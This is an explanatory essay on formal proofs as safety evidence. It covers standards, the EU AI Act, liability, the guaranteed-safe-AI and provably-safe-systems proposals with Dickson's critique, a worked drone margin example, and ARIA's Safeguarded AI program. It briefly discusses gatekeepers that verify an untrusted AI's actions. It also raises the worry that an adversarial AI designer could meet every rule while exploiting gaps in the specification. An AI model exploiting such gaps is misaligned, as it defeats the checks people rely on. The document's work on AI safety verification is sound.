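Standards bodies treat formal proof as one kind of evidence among several. The main international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods for checking whether a neural network is robust and presents them as a complement to statistical testing (ISO/IEC, 2023).

ISO/IEC's draft standard *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022) calls for a good deal of work besides the proof. Developers should describe the domain, meaning the inputs that the network should handle, through clearly defined attributes. For a face detector, these might include a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and a range of camera angles. The training data should represent the inputs the network will receive in use. For a stability criterion, which says that the output stays the same as inputs vary, developers must state the range of inputs, the range of outputs and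 the property they expect. They also need to know the right output beforehand. The draft covers checks during deployment and operation too, since the conditions around a network can change after someone has proved a property of it.

Aviation regulators ask for more than a proof because a network is only one part of an aircraft system. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, issued guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Formal methods are one way to show that a trained network is stable. In an earlier project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, EASA tried these methods on a network that estimates how long a bearing will last. Besides any proof, the guidance calls for a definition of the operating conditions, evidence that the data cover them, and tests on data kept out of training. Developers also have to check the network again once it runs on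 the aircraft's hardware, and give users the explanations they need to do their jobs. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications based on this approach.

The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, including most systems that score people's credit, to be suitably accurate and robust, but doesn't require a formal proof of either. Developers must also manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and let people oversee the system. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Companies that follow a harmonized standard, a European standard that the Commission has officially listed, are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standards bodies fell behind schedule, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. A future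 standard could accept formal proofs as evidence of robustness, but it couldn't remove the duties to allow human oversight and explain decisions, because the Act itself imposes them.

### Who answers when a proved system does harm

*The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) distinguishes two relationships that people often confuse. A contractor has to account to a client for whether the work met their agreement, while someone who causes harm has to account to the victim under general moral and legal standards, whatever any contract says. A proof may satisfy the client if the agreement consists of the specification. But it doesn't satisfy a patient who received an overdose from a pump that met its specification, because the patient never agreed to that specification.

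The table shows who might be held liable, using the example of the painkiller pump, which should deliver at most 10 units in any 60 minutes. Actual liability would depend on the country, the contracts and what each party knew.

| Where the fault lay | Example | Who plausibly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The limit applies to clock hours, so the pump can give 20 units within minutes | Whoever wrote or approved the limit, usually the manufacturer, or the hospital if it supplied the limit |
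| Assumption | The proof assumes a steady clock, but the pump's clock jumps forward | The manufacturer that relied on the clock, and its supplier if the clock was faulty |
| Implementation | The factory installs an older version that nobody proved correct | The manufacturer |
| Use | A nurse loads a drug at twice the intended concentration | The hospital or the nurse, and also the manufacturer if it could have foreseen the mistake and gave no warning |

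US product liability law makes a similar distinction. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, while a design defect makes even a perfectly built product unreasonably dangerous. A proof is good evidence against some departures from the design, but it is no defense if the design itself is defective. It could even help the patient's lawyers by showing that the pump behaved as designed.

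The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, covers software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so meeting the manufacturer's own specification is not a defense. A component maker has a defense if the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from the manufacturer's instructions. If a software firm proved that its code met the pump manufacturer's written limit, the proof could help move liability from the firm to the manufacturer. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses, such as those from being refused credit.

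American military suppliers have a legal defense that depends on meeting a specification. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The Supreme Court held that a supplier isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about but the government didn't. A formal proof could help establish conformity, but a supplier who discovered a dangerous gap in the specification while writing the proof would still have to report it.

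## Systems that act in the physical world

A painkiller pump can exceed its dose limit even if its program has no faults, for example if its clock jumps forward. A proof about a machine that acts in the physical world therefore needs a model of the machine's surroundings as well as its code. The most ambitious proposal of this kind is "guaranteed safe AI", made by Dalrymple and colleagues in 2024. They want powerful AI systems to come with a guarantee about their effects on the world, and they argue that tests alone can't provide one.

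### World model, specification, verifier

The proposal has three parts: a world model of the AI system's surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least a limit on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

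| Part | Low on the scale | In the middle | At or near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: handwritten limits on properties that are fairly easy to formalize | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
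| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 5: an automated search for failures that also looks at the system's internal states | 9: a sound limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The top level for world models uses no world model, because the specification would have to hold in every possible world. A strong guarantee requires a verifier of at least level 8, which can stop after a limited time and still determine how much of the system's possible behavior it hasn't covered.

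A world model doesn't have to predict everything. Nobody can model people both accurately and intelligibly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should contain a set of actions a person might take, and that the verifier should check all of them.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model. Proponents of proving safety with world models reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second reply is weaker, because an attacker has to predict how one plan will unfold, while a verifier has to cover every way harm could happen. People might also be unable to read the attacker's model.

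### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had made a bolder case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They consider an AI system much more intelligent than its makers, whose testers can't rule out attacks they aren't clever enough to think of. But however intelligent the system is, they write, "it can't do what's provably impossible". They conclude that people should build machines that provably can't do certain harmful things, and refuse to run any others.

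As in Necula's scheme, an untrusted AI system could supply a proof with each design, and a small program would check it. People wouldn't need to understand the AI system or find the proofs themselves. Computer chips would run only programs with valid proofs and erase their own cryptographic keys if they detected tampering. If a neural network is too hard to analyze, another program might extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

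Omohundro responds to Rice's theorem by arguing that nobody needs a method that works for every program, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable, as the seL4 team did.

Omohundro also goes too far in claiming that every safe system has a proof of its safety. He bases this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every situation fitting a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. But a machine can be safe in the actual world even though its safety doesn't follow from any axioms people have written down.

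### Dickson's objection

In a 2024 critique of both papers, Andrew Dickson argues mainly that proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no such rules for the situations that matter. No drone comes with a proof that it can't hurt anyone. Dickson reasons that such a proof would be worth a lot of money, so somebody would probably have produced one if it were practical.

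He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 using software that engineers had checked with formal verification. The engineers proved nothing about defective transistors or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

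Dickson doesn't object to using formal models to estimate how often a machine will fail, but he doesn't think anyone should call the result a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues say it is routine to prove that a controller will keep a drone in a safe region. The claims are compatible because these proofs are about models of the drone.

### A drone and a fence

Suppose a drone must not cross a fence. We need to consider only its motion toward the fence. Its speed in that direction changes at the rate

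> a + w

where a is the acceleration from the motors and w is the acceleration from the wind, both in meters per second per second (m/s²). The proof relies on four assumptions:

- The motors can brake at 6 m/s², and they never speed the drone up by more than 2 m/s².
- The wind never pushes the drone by more than 2 m/s².
- The measured distance to the fence is off by at most 3 meters, and the measured speed by at most 0.5 meters per second.
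- The drone starts braking at most half a second after a sensor reading, even if it has to wait for the next reading first.

The model doesn't predict the wind. It allows any pattern of gusts that stays within the limit.

If the sensors show a speed of 9.5 meters per second, the worst case is as follows:

1. The true speed is 10 meters per second.
2. For half a second, the motors and the wind both push the drone toward the fence, at 4 m/s² in total. It travels 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 5.5 meters and reaches 12 meters per second.
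3. The motors then brake at 6 m/s² against a wind of 2 m/s², for a net braking rate of 4 m/s². Stopping from speed v at a rate b takes v²/(2b), which is 12²/8 = 18 meters.
4. The fence is 3 meters closer than the sensors show.

> Margin: 5.5 + 18 + 3 = 26.5 meters

At this speed, the program must brake whenever the measured distance is below 26.5 meters, and the same calculation gives the margin for other speeds. The invariant is that the drone still has room to stop. If a reading shows enough room, the drone can safely wait for the next one. Otherwise it brakes and keeps pushing away from the fence until a reading shows enough room again. A drone that starts with enough room therefore never crosses the fence.

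If the wind pushes at 4 m/s², twice the assumed limit, the drone travels 5.75 meters in the first half second and reaches 13 meters per second. The net braking rate is then only 2 m/s², so it needs another 42 meters to stop. In the worst case, it crosses the fence at almost 10 meters per second and stops about 24 meters beyond it. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the wind was false.

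A margin of 51 meters would have been enough for this wind. But no margin is enough if the wind pushes at 6 m/s² or more, because the brakes then can't slow the drone. The proof therefore needs some limit on the wind. That limit is easier to exceed than it looks, because the push on a hovering drone grows with the square of the wind speed, so a wind about 1.4 times as fast pushes twice as hard.

Dickson would say that the result is an estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this situation. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof meets its specification for n steps with probability at least

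> (1 − ε)ⁿ

If an assumption fails on at most 1 flight in 100,000, the drone has at least a 90% chance of completing 10,000 flights without crossing the fence. That rate has to come from weather records and test flights, and it has to include events the model leaves out, such as a broken motor or a jammed satellite signal.

Omohundro could answer that the proof, unlike any set of test flights, covers every combination of gusts and sensor errors within the limits, including the one an attacker would choose. It also shows the designer what to measure and change. For example, halving the drone's speed reduces the margin to about 12 meters. The drone can monitor the wind and land before the wind reaches the limit, although a sudden gust may not leave enough time.

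### The exchange over physics and engineering

In the online discussion of Dickson's critique, Omohundro disputed the claim that physics has no complete rules. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known laws account for everything in ordinary experience on Earth. Engineers also have models of bearings, fluids and circuits, and know roughly where each model applies. Other participants objected that engineers mostly get these models from measurements rather than from fundamental laws. One of them argued that nobody could use quantum theory alone to predict in detail how water freezes under pressure.

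Even with the right laws, nobody could simulate a complicated system for long. Omohundro replied that a proof doesn't always need a simulation, and gave the example of a weight on a spring. If k is the stiffness of the spring, m the mass, v the speed and x the distance from the resting point, the energy

> ½mv² + ½kx²

never increases unless something pushes the weight. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per meter and 1 joule of energy, the weight can therefore never be more than 10 centimeters from its resting point. The drone proof also avoids simulation, since it covers every pattern of wind at once. But nobody knows a comparable shortcut for a large neural network. Omohundro agreed that the behavior of intelligent systems will be hard to predict in detail, and proposed proving limits on what they can do.

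Omohundro used bridges as an example of guarantees that already work. Engineers follow design rules, and bridges rarely fall. A proof assistant could confirm that a bridge designed by an AI system follows the same rules. One participant replied that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. A designer who wanted a bridge to collapse could look for a design that satisfies every rule and still fails. Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries, and took this as a reason to demand more proof. But the objection is serious if untrusted AI systems do the designing, because they could exploit any gap in the specification.

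Omohundro also mentioned the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Another participant asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep power. In a circuit diagram, power sources never fail, and a model based on fundamental physics would be far too complicated. Omohundro answered that engineers can't prevent all physical failures, but can put accurate limits on their probability and reduce the damage. Such limits are close to the kind of estimate that Dickson accepts, and are a more modest goal than making harm provably impossible.

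Another participant challenged Dickson's claim that no comparable guarantees exist, citing a 2015 formal verification of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. But that proof covers only part of the problem and assumes that aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults, so it is the same kind of guarantee as the drone's.

Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't tell whether a machine is the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden component, so somebody would have to keep inspecting it. Omohundro proposes hardware that detects tampering, with trustworthy records of where each part came from. For software, a zero-knowledge proof can show which committed model gave an answer, so Dickson was too pessimistic in thinking that users of an online chatbot could never match it to a proof. But these proofs are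 still slow to produce, and they can't show what is inside a machine's case.

### "This DNA sequence is harmless"

DNA synthesizers make DNA to order, and some sequences encode dangerous viruses. Suppose we want to prove that a sequence is harmless before a machine makes it. The input is easy to define, because a sequence is a string written in a four-letter alphabet. But the proof would also need an equation linking the sequence to its effects in the human body, like the one that linked the drone's motors and the wind to the result, and nobody has such an equation.

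Dickson considered simulating the body instead. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, which was near the limit of what was possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if they were all that simple and didn't affect each other, simulating one body for a year would take about 10^18 times as much work. A thousandfold improvement since 2022 would still leave a factor of 10^15. The simulation would also need a description of the body's initial state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

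In the drone example, we did not know what the wind would be, so we allowed for any wind up to a limit. If we allowed for any response by the body to a sequence, every sequence might be harmful, and the machine would have to refuse every order. A useful limit would have to come from biology, so our attempt at a proof stops here.

Dickson's criticism applies to part of the proposal, although one of its defenders complained that Dickson had attacked a claim nobody made. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is a much narrower goal, but they also propose keeping the risk of harmful uses of a sequence below a stated limit.

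Omohundro's own version avoids predicting harm by having the synthesizer make only sequences with a digital signature from an authority, such as a government database of safe sequences or a committee that reviews new research. Engineers could plausibly specify and prove this, given assumptions about the hardware and the signature scheme. This guarantee would be valuable, since anyone can now buy a synthesizer without such controls. But the theorem would cover only whether sequences are approved, and whether approved sequences are harmless would still depend on the authority's judgment.

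Software has the same problem. A programmer can prove that a program resists certain attacks, because the proof needs only a model of that program and of what attackers can do to it. Proving that the program will never harm another system is much harder, because the proof would need a model of every system the program might contact. A participant in the discussion pointed out that a series of ordinary requests could happen to trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet.

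### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

Dalrymple also designed and initially directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA (2024) announced the program with a first funding call of £3.5 million. The original plan was to build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, spend £18 million on training AI systems to use them, and then try the results in settings such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that success would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

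The program has changed direction twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed because he expected ordinary frontier models to soon gain many of the same abilities. ARIA later canceled its planned second call for applications in physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can run a similar model without it.

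Nora Ammann, who worked on the program from the start and coauthored the paper on guaranteed safe AI, has since taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million into tools and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier program by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Work on physical systems such as power networks and medical devices is supposed to follow as the tools improve, but Ammann's program ends in late 2027.

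ARIA opened the call for cybersecurity proposals on May 20 (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026). Some teams will build and verify critical components, and others will try to break them. The awards are £2.5–3.5 million for each team of builders and £2–3 million for attackers, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). Funding for builders has since become available on a rolling basis, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. *Funded projects* also lists several of the theory projects as closed and others as active, including one on certificates for systems that involve chance.

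The program has reported little so far about physical systems. ARIA highlights a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals, modeled the processes mathematically, and identified promising uses. This is useful preparation, but neither ARIA's program page nor Ammann's thesis describes a physical system operating under a guarantee. ARIA says it changed direction because of the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. It doesn't say that proofs about physical systems had failed, but the claim that Dickson disputes remains largely untested.

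### Where the sides part, and what cheap proofs change

| Disagreement | What cheap proofs change |
|---|---|
| Will AI make verification practical soon enough? | A great deal for software; much less for models of the physical world |
| Can a world model be accurate or cautious enough? | Engineers can prove a property under many models, but only measurements show which model fits |
| Can a narrow rule, such as "make only approved sequences", replace "do no harm"? | Attempted proofs can expose gaps in the rule, but people still have to decide whether it is enough |
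| Can anyone confirm that a machine matches its proof? | Engineers can verify more chip designs, but somebody still has to inspect the chips |
| Is a limit on the probability of failure good enough? | Nothing, because the answer depends on how bad a failure would be |
| Would secure infrastructure protect people from an AI system that builds its own? | Nothing |

Later events have done more to settle the first disagreement than the others. In 2024, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proofs, but predicted that major help against serious AI threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all. That prediction was too pessimistic for cyberattacks, since AI models have already proved security properties of software in daily use. His doubts about modeling and specification have held up better.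 Ammann, who takes the other side, also expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs.

Dickson also disagrees with Dalrymple and colleagues about how much certainty is worth having. Dickson argues that a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would make a guarantee for a DNA synthesizer nearly worthless. A farmer might be happy with a 1% chance that a drone strays into an empty field.

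The drone example also shows that cheap proofs help more with software than with a simple stopping margin. The margin took four steps of arithmetic, so the designer would gain more from better wind data than from a faster prover. But the program that reads the sensors and controls the motors may have thousands of lines, and until recently few drone makers could afford to verify it.
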